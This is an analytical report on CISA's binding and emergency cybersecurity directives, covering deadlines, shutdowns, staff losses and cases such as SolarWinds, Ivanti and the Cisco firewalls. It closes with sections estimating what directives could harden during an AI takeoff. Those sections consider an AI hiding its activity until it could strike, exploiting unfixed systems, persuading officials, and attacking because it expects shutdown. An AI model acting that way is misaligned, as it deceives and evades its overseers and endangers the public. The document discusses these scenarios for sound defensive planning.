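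Agencies may have already planned to replace some of the devices. They can also move money from other projects, and Congress can add funds. But an agency that has to replace hundreds of devices it had hoped to keep may not find the money in time. Its plan should then name the budget as the obstacle and give a purchase date in a later fiscal year. OMB could help more by approving a transfer early than by questioning the agency after the deadline.

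### Shutdowns

During a shutdown, an agency may keep only staff whose work can legally continue without funding, such as protecting life and property. If a government-wide shutdown is causing delays, agencies all slow down at about the same time, as they probably did to some extent in 2018–19.

CISA has gone through two more shutdowns since then. The first lasted 43 days in the fall of 2025. The second began in February 2026 and affected only DHS, so most other agencies could keep patching but had less support from CISA.

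A few days earlier, Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, had told a House panel that a shutdown would hamper CISA's work on directives such as BOD 26-02, which was only a week old, according to Federal News Network's *DHS officials warn about shutdown impacts* (2026). He expected about 900 people, a third of the staff, to keep working without pay. In late March, five weeks into the shutdown, Andersen testified that about 40 percent of the staff were working. He wrote in his testimony that most of CISA's proactive services and planning were "paused or significantly scaled back", as quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*.

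Semafor's *Hackers hit Patel email while cyber defenses weakened by shutdown* reported that CISA was largely limited to responding to imminent threats during the shutdown. Agencies had three months to complete their first BOD 26-02 inventories, and for more than a third of that time they therefore had much less help than usual from CISA.

None of these accounts covers CISA's outside scans. The scans are mostly automatic, so CISA may have kept them running while it cut back on work that needs people, such as assessments and advice. But a scan report is less useful if nobody is available to answer an agency's questions or follow up when the agency is late.

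Only Congress and the president can prevent a shutdown. Agencies can limit the damage by deciding in advance that patching exposed systems counts as protecting property, and by keeping the staff who do the patching on duty.

### CISA's smaller staff

CISA has also lost staff for reasons other than shutdowns. According to MeriTalk, it had 3,300 employees in January 2025, 2,540 in May 2025 and 2,389 by March 2026. That 28 percent drop is slightly less than the "third" that most accounts give. Gottumukkala told the House panel that management reassigned about 70 CISA employees to other parts of DHS in 2025, including immigration enforcement, while about 30 moved to CISA from elsewhere in DHS. Andersen said that six technical experts on teams such as threat hunting resigned in one day during the DHS shutdown.

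There is little public evidence of how the cuts affected directives. McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, reported that CISA has scaled back its help to infrastructure operators, but that is separate from its work with federal agencies. CISA added flaws to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities about 45 percent faster in 2026 than in 2025, by KBY Technologies' count. But keeping up a public list takes far fewer people than assessing important systems or checking what agencies have done inside their networks, so the cuts may have done more harm to those assessments and checks.

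House Democrats sent GAO a letter in August 2026 asking it to examine the effects of the cuts, writing that "little is known" about them (Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw, 2026). If GAO accepts and the study takes about 16 months, as its audit of the directives did, the results would come out around the end of 2027, after both replacement deadlines in BOD 26-02.

CISA's plans for its workforce are hard to reconcile. The administration's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would eliminate nearly 900 more positions, but in June the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, said he wanted to recruit about 600 people, according to MeriTalk. He expected hiring to take at least 12 months after the Senate confirmed a new director. The nominee, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, had a hearing scheduled for 19 November.

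CISA is losing experience in the area that BOD 26-04 depends on most. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee its work on tracking software flaws, planned to start a new job in November, a month before the three-day deadlines take effect (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). CISA has also started a yearlong review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

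### Do tight deadlines help?

DHS credits its deadlines with speeding up patching. Agencies' response to the email directive supports this view, since they did little more than the next deadline required. If agencies work to the deadline, a longer one slows down those that could have finished sooner. If DHS had given everyone two years under BOD 16-02, some of the five sampled agencies that finished within 45 days might have left their firewalls vulnerable for much longer.

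Others argue that a deadline doesn't give an agency the staff, money or patch it needs. As Nost told TechTarget, "You can't just say 'remediate faster' in a lot of cases." Theresa Lanowitz, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, also thought some organizations would be unable to meet the timeline in BOD 26-04. An agency that can't meet a deadline still has to explain itself. Under BOD 16-02, an agency that filed a plan in November 2016 and finished in October 2018 had to send DHS an update every 30 days, or about two dozen updates, which took staff time that could have gone to replacing devices.

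These reports still had some use. OMB learned from agencies' plans which agencies were short of money, and DHS learned about the 3DES problem because agencies told it. Reporting helps when someone reads the reports and removes the obstacles. CISA has fewer people to do that than it had two years ago, so when a tight deadline produces many plans, it is now more likely that nobody will act on them.

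CISA requires less work at once in its 2026 directives. BOD 26-04 lets agencies put off fixing the least dangerous flaws, and BOD 26-02 requires quick software updates but allows at least a year to replace hardware. Agencies that can act quickly still face pressure to do so, but the others do not have to buy and install new firewalls in 45 days.

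## Emergency directives and the fastest federal responses

CISA sets its shortest deadlines in emergency directives, which Congress authorized in 2015 for substantial threats. Some have given agencies two days or less to act, and the SolarWinds directive required them to disconnect the product immediately.

CISA rarely issues emergency directives. By its own count, the SolarWinds order of December 2020 was only the fifth. CISA gives similar reasons each time: attackers are exploiting a product or could easily start, many agencies use it, and a break-in could do grave damage. In *Emergency Directive 20-04* (2020), CISA added that the flaw was still present more than 30 days after the vendor had released an update. Agencies' delay in installing updates can therefore prompt an emergency directive as much as the speed of attackers can.

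### Why disconnecting is faster than patching

To patch a system, an agency has to get the patch from the vendor, pick the right version for each model, test it, and find a time to restart the machine. Disconnecting the system avoids these steps. It also works when nobody yet knows how to fix the flaw, as with SolarWinds, when CISA called disconnection "the only known mitigation measure currently available."

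An agency still has to know where the product is running. But with a list, even an agency that patches slowly can act quickly, as the IRS did when the Treasury asked it to isolate about a thousand machines.

CISA's guidance for *ED 21-01*, the SolarWinds order, required agencies that could copy a machine's memory, or were looking for a contractor who could, to disconnect the machine from the network but leave it powered on. Other agencies had to power the machine down, which destroyed any evidence in memory.

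When an agency disconnects a machine, it loses whatever the machine was doing. Disconnection also does nothing about an intruder who has already moved to other machines or stolen passwords. It mostly gives the agency time to do slower work.

### Zerologon: patching over a weekend

On 11 August 2020, Microsoft released an update for Zerologon, a flaw affecting domain controllers, the Windows servers that check who may log in to a network. An attacker who could reach one of these servers could take over every account it managed without a password.

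CISA issued ED 20-04 on Friday 18 September 2020 and gave agencies until 11:59 PM on Monday to update every domain controller or remove it from the network. Code for exploiting the flaw that the update fixed had become public earlier that month, and CISA (2020) assumed that attackers were already using it.

Agencies had between three and four days, including a weekend. That is fast for servers that everyone in the building depends on, but the update had already been available for 38 days. An agency that had begun testing in August only had to finish, so the episode is weak evidence of how fast agencies could install a brand-new patch.

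Each department's chief information officer had to attest by Wednesday that the work was done. CISA planned to validate compliance, and its director was to start contacting late agencies on 1 October. The agencies' reports are not public. CISA later closed the directive along with nine others, but the closure doesn't show how many agencies had finished by that Monday.

CISA used a similar schedule in August 2025 for a flaw in Microsoft Exchange email servers. CISA (2025) issued ED 25-02 on a Thursday and gave agencies until 9 AM on Monday to make the required changes if they had a hybrid setup, in which an agency's own Exchange servers work together with Microsoft's cloud email. *ED 25-02* (2025) also required agencies to disconnect any server too old to receive Microsoft's April update. In both cases, agencies could have done the work at an ordinary pace in the weeks or months before the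 weekend rush.

### SolarWinds: unplugging overnight

Many federal agencies used Orion, a SolarWinds product that monitors the devices on a network. Russia's foreign intelligence service got into SolarWinds' systems and hid a back door in Orion updates, which customers then installed.

SC Media reported that CISA issued ED 21-01 on the evening of Sunday 13 December 2020, after Reuters revealed that hackers had taken information from the Treasury and a Commerce Department agency. CISA (2020) told agencies to disconnect or power down SolarWinds Orion immediately, though those with trained staff had to copy the machines' memory first. Chief information officers had to attest by noon on Monday that their agencies had disconnected or shut down the product.

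That gave agencies well under a day to comply, the shortest deadline of the main cases. Again, the evidence that they complied is their own attestations.

CISA's speed made its order less accurate. It ordered agencies to disconnect a range of versions, and on 18 December it announced that only some of them contained the back door. Some agencies must have gone at least five days without a monitoring tool that turned out to be uninfected. CISA could not have known on the Sunday night which versions were infected, and waiting until Friday to find out would have left those versions running.

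Restoring Orion took much longer. CISA barred agencies from reinstalling it until CISA issued instructions, and published the conditions for rebuilding affected installations on 6 January 2021, 24 days after the order. Agencies first had to investigate their networks. If they found no sign that the intruders had gone beyond initial contact, they could report to CISA and rebuild. Otherwise, the machines had to stay disconnected until the agency had consulted CISA.

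In April 2021, agencies with evidence of further activity received instructions for evicting the intruders, which they had to carry out by noon on 16 July. Any that could not finish had to give CISA a plan with a completion date. The same directive therefore gave agencies less than a day to disconnect Orion and about seven months to remove the intruders. Disconnecting Orion alone could not have removed them, because CISA had evidence that they had also entered by routes unrelated to the software.

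In January 2022, GAO reviewed the federal responses to the SolarWinds breach and to attacks on Microsoft Exchange. CISA had issued an emergency directive on the Exchange attacks in March 2021, a day after Microsoft disclosed them. GAO reported that the SolarWinds intruders had breached the company's own network as early as January 2019. Agencies told GAO that sharing information with one another was often slow and difficult, and that they could collect only limited evidence because some had preserved much less data than others.

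CISA's conditions for running Orion again included keeping its logs for at least 180 days. That is an improvement for agencies that had kept less, but 180 days of logs would not have reached back to the first tampered updates, which went out in March 2020, about nine months before anyone noticed.

### Ivanti: when the first order failed

Ivanti Connect Secure is a gateway that lets staff reach an agency's network from home. Attackers had been exploiting flaws in it since early December 2023, and Ivanti disclosed them on 10 January 2024, before it had patches. On Friday 19 January, CISA (2024) issued ED 24-01, which covered Connect Secure and a related product, Ivanti Policy Secure. It ordered agencies to apply temporary protective settings, remove any compromised product and install updates within 48 hours of their release.

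According to CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1*, some attackers found ways around the settings and erased enough traces to make the tool that checked for tampering less useful. Duo reported that Ivanti had also delayed its patches and discovered a third flaw that attackers were exploiting.

On Wednesday 31 January, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect every instance of both products by 11:59 PM on Friday. By the time Federal News Network reported the order, agencies had just over 24 hours left. Ivanti released its first patches that Wednesday, but CISA still required disconnection because a patch would not have removed intruders who were already inside.

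An agency could reconnect a device after resetting it to factory settings, rebuilding it with current software, and replacing the certificates, keys and passwords it had held. The outage therefore had no fixed length, and a well-staffed agency could end it sooner. Agencies then had to assume that attackers had compromised the accounts associated with the product, and to reset passwords twice by 1 March.

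It is harder to say whether CISA should have ordered disconnection on 19 January. That would have ended the exposure 12 days earlier, but agencies would have spent those days without the gateway and with no patch available. CISA's first choice was reasonable if the temporary settings worked. An agency with another way for staff to connect would have lost little by disconnecting early.

By 1 June 2024, CISA was to send senior officials a report on agencies' progress. The order did not call for a public version.

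### Cisco firewalls: patched on paper

In 2025, attackers exploited previously unknown flaws in Cisco's ASA firewalls. They also altered the memory that a firewall reads when it starts up, so their access could survive restarts and upgrades. CISA issued ED 25-03 on Thursday 25 September, and most of the work was due by 11:59 PM the next day.

By Friday, 26 September, agencies had to send CISA a copy of the memory of every public-facing ASA hardware device and install Cisco's updates on the devices that would stay in service. If CISA found signs of an intruder, the agency had to disconnect the device immediately without powering it off. Agencies had until 30 September to permanently disconnect models whose support was ending by that date. An agency that could not do so for mission-critical reasons had to patch the device by the same Friday, explain the need and plan to retire it. Agencies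 had to submit a full inventory by 2 October.

On 12 November, 47 days after the patching deadline, CISA announced that its analysis of agencies' reports had found devices marked "patched" that were still running vulnerable software. Help Net Security's *“Patched” but still exposed* quoted CISA as saying it was tracking active exploitation of these versions inside federal agencies.

The false reports were probably honest mistakes. SecurityWeek reported that some agencies had been unable to find the latest software for their devices. An agency that installed an update that wasn't recent enough could mark the device as patched in good faith. CISA found the errors in data the agencies had sent it, so the reports presumably included version numbers. If CISA had listed the acceptable versions in September and checked each report against the list, it could have caught the errors in early October.

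The government-wide shutdown may have contributed to the delay. It began on 1 October, the day before the inventories were due, and ended on the day CISA announced the problem.

CISA ordered agencies to update the remaining devices, and its *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* listed the minimum fixed software version for each product line.

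Agencies that had installed the right version could still be compromised. In April 2026, CISA disclosed that attackers had used the same two flaws to install malware called Firestarter, and SecurityWeek (2026) reported that it had infected at least one federal agency. According to CISA, the malware can survive patching and restarts, and it lets attackers return without exploiting the flaws again. Cisco (2026) confirmed that the malware survived an upgrade to the company's September 2025 fixes.

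CISA updated the directive on 23 April. Agencies had until the end of 24 April to check their devices again and install a new patch, and until 30 April to do a hard reset. FedRAMP (2026) defined this for cloud providers as physically unplugging the device. A clean result from September no longer counted, because CISA could not detect Firestarter then. The Record reported that agencies also had to submit another inventory by 1 May, and that CISA repeatedly warned that the September actions were not enough.

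The directive's compliance figures have another weakness in how they cover cloud services. FedRAMP (2025) told agencies to assume that a provider was unaffected if it did not respond. This saved agencies from following up with hundreds of companies, but it meant they treated a provider that ignored the message the same as one with no Cisco firewalls.

### Two days in February 2026

The best test of patching speed is ED 26-03, which CISA issued on 25 February 2026. It concerned flaws in Cisco's SD-WAN products, which manage the connections between an organization's offices. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws*, one flaw had the maximum severity score of 10 and could give an attacker administrative control without a login.

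Agencies had to list their affected systems by the end of Thursday and patch two flaws by 5 PM on Friday (MeriTalk (2026)). FedRAMP's notice to cloud providers, *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026), went out at 5:55 PM Eastern on Wednesday, so agencies had at least 47 hours to patch. Unlike the Zerologon weekend, these were working days, and agencies could not easily leave the systems unplugged.

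Agencies had more to do after patching. CISA (2026) added new actions on 11 March, and agencies' reports continued until 23 March. Incident responders also found another SD-WAN flaw in March. Cisco released a patch for it on a Thursday in May, and agencies had until Sunday to install it, according to The Record.

Emergency orders are no longer much faster than routine ones. When CISA listed two flaws in the PHP programming language on 26 October 2026, it gave agencies three days under BOD 26-04, as MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reported. An emergency directive mainly adds the power to order unusual steps, such as disconnecting a product from every civilian network.

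### Which delay was longest?

A deadline covers only the last part of an attack's history. It excludes the time the intruders spent undetected and the time defenders took to issue an order.

| Case | Intrusion to discovery | Discovery to order | Order to deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerologon, 2020 | No intrusion established | 38 days after the update | 3 to 4 days to patch |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About 9 months | Less than a week | Under a day to disconnect |
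| Ivanti, 2024 | Up to 5 weeks | 9 days to the first order, 21 to the disconnection order | About 2 days to disconnect |
| Cisco firewalls, 2025 | Unknown, possibly a year or more | About 4 months | Under 2 days to check and patch |
| Cisco SD-WAN, 2026 | Probably more than 2 years | Not public | About 2 days to patch |

Some cases have more than one possible discovery date. For Zerologon, the table counts from Microsoft's update. For Ivanti, it counts from the company's public disclosure, although investigators had seen the attacks earlier. For SolarWinds, it counts from 8 December 2020, when the security company FireEye disclosed the break-in that led to the back door's discovery. The SD-WAN intrusion date comes from Hackread's *US Agencies Face CISA Deadline Over Critical Cisco SD-WAN Flaw* (2026), which dates the exposure of federal data to 2023.

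The Cisco firewall case has the longest known delay between discovery and order. Cisco has said that government agencies asked it in May 2025 to investigate attacks, and CISA issued its order in late September. The investigators presumably needed much of that time to work out which flaws the attackers were using, and Cisco needed some of it to write the updates. An earlier warning without a patch would have alerted other attackers and left disconnection as agencies' main remedy. Cisco assessed that the attackers had been able to alter the firewalls' startup memory since at least 2024, but that doesn't show when they first entered a federal network.

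In the SolarWinds compromise, the time agencies took to comply with the order accounted for almost none of the exposure. If an agency had installed a tampered update in March 2020 and disconnected the software a day after the order, the intruders would have had access for about 270 days. Disconnecting it within an hour would have shortened that access by less than half a percent, while detecting the back door a month earlier would have shortened it by 11 percent.

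Complying quickly with an order matters more when the order or the patch helps other attackers find the flaw. The SolarWinds back door was useful mainly to the people who had planted it, but anyone could use the published Zerologon exploit code. For a flaw like Zerologon, the days just after disclosure may be the most dangerous, so a four-day deadline could prevent much more of the risk than the few days it saves would suggest.

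The last column of the table lists deadlines, and agencies' actual compliance times are mostly unknown. The one clear exception is the Cisco firewalls, where some agencies were still running vulnerable software seven weeks after the patching deadline.

### What the speed costs

The most obvious drawback of disconnecting a product is losing the service it provides. Agencies that disconnected Orion had less information about their own networks while they were searching them for intruders. Those that disconnected Ivanti gateways lost a way for staff to work remotely. An agency with a backup can avoid most of this. One that runs its firewalls in pairs, for instance, can reset them one at a time while the other carries the traffic. Spare capacity costs money in years without an emergency, but it probably speeds up emergency responses more than anything in the directive itself.

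Emergency orders also take up the time of a small group of specialists. The people who can copy a firewall's memory are often the same people who patch it, and they may also be answering CISA's questions about an earlier order. CISA offers technical help to agencies that lack the skills, but its own staff are overworked too. It issued ED 26-03 during the DHS shutdown, when, as ExecutiveGov quoted CISA's acting director as saying, its frontline experts were doing critical work without pay.

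The spring of 2026 shows how quickly such orders can pile up. All of these deadlines concerned network equipment:

| Deadline in 2026 | What agencies had to do | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | List SD-WAN systems | ED 26-03 |
| 27 February | Patch SD-WAN systems | ED 26-03 |
| 23 March | Send the last of the SD-WAN reports | ED 26-03 |
| 24 April | Check Cisco firewalls for Firestarter and patch them | ED 25-03 |
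| 30 April | Hard-reset the firewalls | ED 25-03 |
| 1 May | Send an inventory of Cisco Firepower devices | ED 25-03 |
| 5 May | Report unsupported edge devices | BOD 26-02 |
| A Sunday in May | Patch another SD-WAN flaw | CISA's catalog, with ED 26-03 guidance |

Three of the eight deadlines were for inventories of overlapping kinds of equipment. An agency with a complete, current list of its network devices could have answered all three from the same records, while an agency without one had to search its networks each time.

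There is no public figure for how many emergency directives an agency can carry out at once, but the long follow-up work makes overlap likely even when CISA issues few. If CISA issued one every two months and each took seven months to finish, as eviction did in the SolarWinds case, an agency would have three or four open at any time. Most would be in a slow phase of investigation and rebuilding, but any of them could need urgent work again, as ED 25-03 did seven months after it began.

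An agency's ability to disconnect a system depends on having a backup. For example, it can unplug a remote-access gateway if another product does the same job. If CISA ordered agencies to disconnect both products in the same week, staff outside the office would lose access, and the agency would have to either violate the order or stop work.

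## Estimating what a directive could harden during an AI takeoff

Over eleven years of directives, agencies' measured response times have ranged from hours to unplug a product to years to replace network equipment. An estimate of what agencies could harden during an AI takeoff also depends on the length of the takeoff, and published guesses run from minutes to decades. Estimating for several lengths is safer than assuming one.

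### How long a takeoff might last

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified AI takeoffs as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) or slow (decades or centuries). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, he treated the speed of improvement as the effort going into AI divided by how hard AI is to improve. He expected effort to grow once AI reaches human level, because investors would invest more and the AI would do more of the research itself. He expected the difficulty to stay level or fall, so he concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

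The guide describes this argument as unconvincing. The most disputed step is the claim that one project would soon supply most of the inputs to its own improvement.

AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Such a takeoff would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, looked for historical cases in which output had doubled faster than this pattern allows. He found two, both before 3000 BC, a period with thin records.

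Christiano's definition matters to defenders because it implies years of obvious warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, expected no such warning (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep economic growth near 5 percent a year until an AI was powerful enough to get around them. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Tom Davidson's model falls in between. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports his estimate of about three years from AI that can do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

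The newest work tries to measure the feedback loop directly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when AI progress would keep speeding up without any extra staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

- the return to research effort, which they put at about 1
- the percentage gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many AI benchmarks
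- the number of points gained when algorithms become more efficient, which they put at about 6.5

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1, so each point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's models from February 2025 and February 2026, which are 16 points apart. Engineers at the company reported working four times as fast with AI, while early 2025 studies had found no clear gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham's team thinks even that is too high.

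So the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself, but only by a small margin. If research effort has really been growing half as fast as they assumed, the return to it is 2 instead of 1, the threshold drops to about 8 percent, and 9 percent would exceed it. They also expect the gain per point to keep rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones. In August, the group judged that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. It also began to model the training a company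 must do before better software gives it a better AI, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts. The forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, so a government slowdown would make AI development take longer than they predict.

Defenders may have less time than any of these figures suggest, because attackers don't need a fully superhuman AI. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to advance first in tasks where a computer can check the result, such as software development and mathematics. Breaking into a computer is one of these tasks, since an exploit either works or it doesn't, but scheduling downtime to restart a payroll server is not.

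### A procedure in five steps

1. Choose a window, meaning the time before attackers can do whatever the defense has to stop.
2. Subtract the time it takes to notice the danger and to issue an order.
3. Look up the share of that kind of work that agencies have finished in the time left.
4. Multiply by the share of important systems that the order binds.
5. Ask which attacks would still work.

The hardened share of systems is b × f(W − n − i), where b is the share of systems the directive binds, W is the window, n is the time to notice, i is the time to issue the directive, and f is the share of bound systems finished in the time left.

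The third step works only if the past job resembles the new one, since agencies can edit an email setting far faster than they can replace a firewall. If the record shows only that agencies finished half the work in m days, the share finished in t days can be estimated as 1 − 2^(−t/m), which assumes they complete a constant fraction of the remaining work each day. This overstates progress toward the end, when the remaining work goes more slowly.

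The time to notice is the least certain number. The first sign might be an attack, a jump in AI companies' own measurements or a warning from an intelligence agency, and there is no record of how long any of these takes to reach someone who can issue an order. The examples that follow use delays from ordinary cybersecurity as stand-ins.

### Three windows

Suppose the window is three days, and CISA notices the danger at once and takes one day to issue an emergency directive, as it did after Microsoft disclosed the Exchange attacks in March 2021. That leaves agencies two days. In their best years they took a median of six days to fix critical internet-facing flaws, and at that rate they would fix about 21 percent in two days. They had 30 days to comply then, so they might fix more under a three-day deadline.

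Agencies would do better by disconnecting systems. The IRS isolated 97 percent of about a thousand machines within four business days when the Treasury asked. But if CISA took five days to issue the order, as it did after FireEye disclosed that it had been breached in the SolarWinds case, the time to act would run out before agencies received it.

A three-month window allows more, but agencies would lose half of it before they start. A new flaw inside agencies' networks can take 17 days to reach CISA's dashboard under BOD 23-01, and DHS issued BOD 16-02 four weeks after its technical report. Together, these delays would leave 45 days, enough to patch most critical flaws but not to replace much equipment. Agencies had fixed about half of the network devices covered by BOD 16-02 after six months, so they would finish about 16 percent in 45 days.

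In a two-year takeoff, agencies would still have 432 days left after a much more pessimistic delay of nine months, the time the SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed, plus the same four weeks for the order.

| Window | Days left | Work | Share agencies would finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2 | Patch critical internet-facing flaws | 21% |
| 3 months | 45 | Patch critical internet-facing flaws | 61 to 87%, or slightly more |
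| 3 months | 45 | Set email domains to "reject" | 12 to 18%, most of them already set before the order |
| 3 months | 45 | Fix or replace network devices | 16% |
| 2 years | 432 | Set email domains to "reject" | 74%, or slightly more |
| 2 years | 432 | Fix or replace network devices | 81% |
| 2 years | 432 | Fix serious weaknesses in high value assets | About 62% |

The figures for network devices and high value assets come from agencies' own reports. GAO could not confirm one in six claims of completion in its sample. If that share of all claims were false, the 81 percent would fall to about 67 percent.

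The three-month email figure is low partly because agencies had a year to reach "reject" and worked to that deadline. An order with a 45-day deadline would probably get well past 18 percent, though agencies that skipped the monitoring stage would block some of their own mail.

### Which systems the order binds

For federal email, Agari's 74 percent already includes the exempt defense and intelligence domains, so applying the fourth step, the discount for exempt domains, would count them twice. The figure for bound domains alone is 79 percent, and multiplying it by their 94 percent share of the list also gives 74 percent.

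Directives bind only federal civilian agencies, so they would harden a much smaller share of the country's important computer systems. Nobody has published the share that belongs to those agencies. If it were 5 percent, an invented figure, then two years of work that hardened 81 percent of the agencies' network devices would cover about 4 percent of the national total.

Private organizations also fix flaws without an order, so an order raises the share of flaws fixed by b × (f − g), where b is the share of systems it binds, f is the share of flaws fixed by the due date under the order, and g is the share that would have been fixed anyway. Bitsight's 2023 data are consistent with agencies fixing about 39 percent of listed flaws by the due date and other organizations about 24 percent. At those rates, an order binding 5 percent of systems raises the national share by less than one percentage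 point. Binding every system would raise it by about 15 points if private companies responded as agencies did.

### Which attacks remain

Multiplying again by the share of attacks that the ordered fix would stop gives the right answer only if the attacker picks methods at random. A capable attacker looks for whichever method still works, and the result depends on whether the attacker needs one gap or several.

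Suppose an agency has a 74 percent chance of having secured its email domain, an 85 percent chance of having patched its public server and an 81 percent chance of having replaced its old firewall. If these chances are independent, an attack that works only when all three defenses are missing has less than a 1 percent chance of success, and an attack that works through any one gap has a 49 percent chance. An agency that is slow at one job is probably slow at the others, which raises the first attack's chance of success and lowers the second's.

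### The argument that directives cannot matter

There are several arguments, some stronger than others, that directives would be useless in a takeoff even if every figure so far is correct. According to these arguments, an AI able to threaten a government would use flaws that nobody else knows about, find whatever agencies had left unfixed, come in through private companies or the AI laboratories, steal passwords, persuade people to help it, and do all this before any deadline passed.

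Patching orders don't work against unknown flaws, but CISA can also order agencies to reduce what attackers can reach, as it did with management interfaces in BOD 23-02 and with Ivanti gateways. Both measures protect against flaws that nobody has found yet, at least on the systems they cover.

The bigger difficulty is that an attacker might wait. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to hide 95 percent of its activity would take no hostile action because it would expect to get caught, while one able to hide everything would strike. If he is right, the small early attacks that would normally warn CISA might never happen, and its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities would not list the flaws the AI planned to use until too late. BOD 26-04's three-day rule for unlisted flaws offers some protection, but it covers only published flaws.

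How much the servers left unfixed matter depends on what the attacker wants. If 15 percent are still vulnerable, an attacker who tries ten at random has an 80 percent chance of getting into at least one, and an automated attacker can try them all. An order that leaves 15 percent unfixed has therefore achieved little if one foothold in any agency is enough to do lasting damage, but it has cut the damage by 85 percent if the attacker needs to disable many agencies at once. Most federal systems are probably closer to the second case, but a single break-in spreads from a few of them, such as widely used software suppliers and login services.

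CISA's directives do not bind private systems under present law. This limit matters most for the AI laboratories, because a takeoff would start inside them. The AI Futures Project wrote in August that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents. FedRAMP's rules could cover a laboratory's cloud product for government customers, but it is not clear that they could cover the computers on which it trains its next model.

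A directive can address stolen passwords, which a patch can't fix. During the Ivanti emergency, for example, CISA had agencies reset passwords. But agencies got about seven months to remove the SolarWinds intruders, so a directive against stolen credentials fits a two-year window and is nearly useless in a three-day one.

The skeptic's case is strongest on persuasion. DMARC does not stop a plausible message from another domain, a phone call, or bad advice from an official's trusted AI assistant. A directive could require two people to approve a dangerous change, but an attacker could still succeed by persuading both.

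### When attackers are faster than the deadline

Some evidence suggests that AI is already useful to attackers. For example, AI agents reportedly used a Linux flaw to take over a system. But this evidence does not show how many machines attackers could attack in a day, and whether deadlines help depends on that number.

The table compares agencies that patch on the last day of a 3-day deadline with agencies that patch on the last day of a 14-day one. The comparison is based on the assumptions that attacks on a flaw begin the day its patch comes out and that each unpatched machine then faces the same chance of attack every day.

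| Chance of attack per day | Hit within 3 days | Hit within 14 days | Saved by the shorter deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 25% | 19% |
| 10% | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| 50% | 88% | Nearly 100% | 12% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 100% | Under 1% |

A short deadline helps most when attackers are moderately fast. As AI raises the share of unpatched machines they compromise from 2 percent a day to 10 percent, the case for a three-day deadline gets stronger. At much higher rates the deadline helps far less, because almost every machine is compromised by the second day. The skeptic's premise therefore holds for an extreme attacker, but not for one only several times faster than today's. At 90 percent a day, the agency has to take the machine off the internet, or remove that whole type of flaw from it, before the patch exists.

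### The case for hardening by order

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives the most developed reply to this pessimism in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that the scenario's leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay about where they are, even though the scenario also has cures for cancer and aging by 2029. If technology moves that fast, he argues, defenders will have much better tools too.

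He thinks defenders have the long-run advantage in cybersecurity. At first, an attacker with the only superhuman bug finder would find many bugs. Once such tools are widely available, developers would run them before releasing anything, and the attacker would find few bugs left. He expects bugs to persist in unimportant software and where it is hard to work out what people want the program to do. Part of his evidence is a trend in bug rates compiled by an AI research tool, which is thin support for such a strong claim. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most cybersecurity experts.

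Even if he is right about the endgame, agencies have to get through a transition first, and they still run equipment that its makers no longer support. Secure new software helps only after agencies install it. Directives are one way to shorten the transition.

An order issued before the takeoff saves the time spent noticing and drafting. In the three-month window, agencies would have all 90 days and could fix or replace about 29 percent of their network devices instead of 16 percent. In the three-day window, patching would rise from 21 percent to 29 percent. In the two-year window, skipping the four weeks of drafting adds only about two percentage points. Preparing orders early therefore helps most if the takeoff is short.

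Some orders also remove a whole class of attack. Once a domain's DMARC policy is set to "reject", receiving servers that check DMARC refuse forged mail from it, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Similarly, neither can directly attack a management page from the internet if it can't be reached from there. These measures don't need updating every time someone finds a flaw, so they keep working when attackers get faster. Most take longer to put in place than a patch, which is another reason to order them ahead of time.

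Disconnection is the only measure that agencies can complete within days. They could do without Orion for weeks, but a takeoff might last months. An agency that stayed offline that long would stop doing much of its work, which might be enough for an attacker.

Buterin also considers delay valuable in itself, since superintelligent AI in ten years is less risky than in three. By the procedure's rough estimate, stretching the three-month window to six would give agencies 135 days after the order instead of 45, and they would fix or replace about 40 percent of their network devices instead of 16 percent. Partial defenses can provide some of that delay. He argues that an AI already in a strong position might not attack at all if the attack had a high chance of even partly failing. This applies much less to an AI that expects people to shut it down soon, because it has little to lose.

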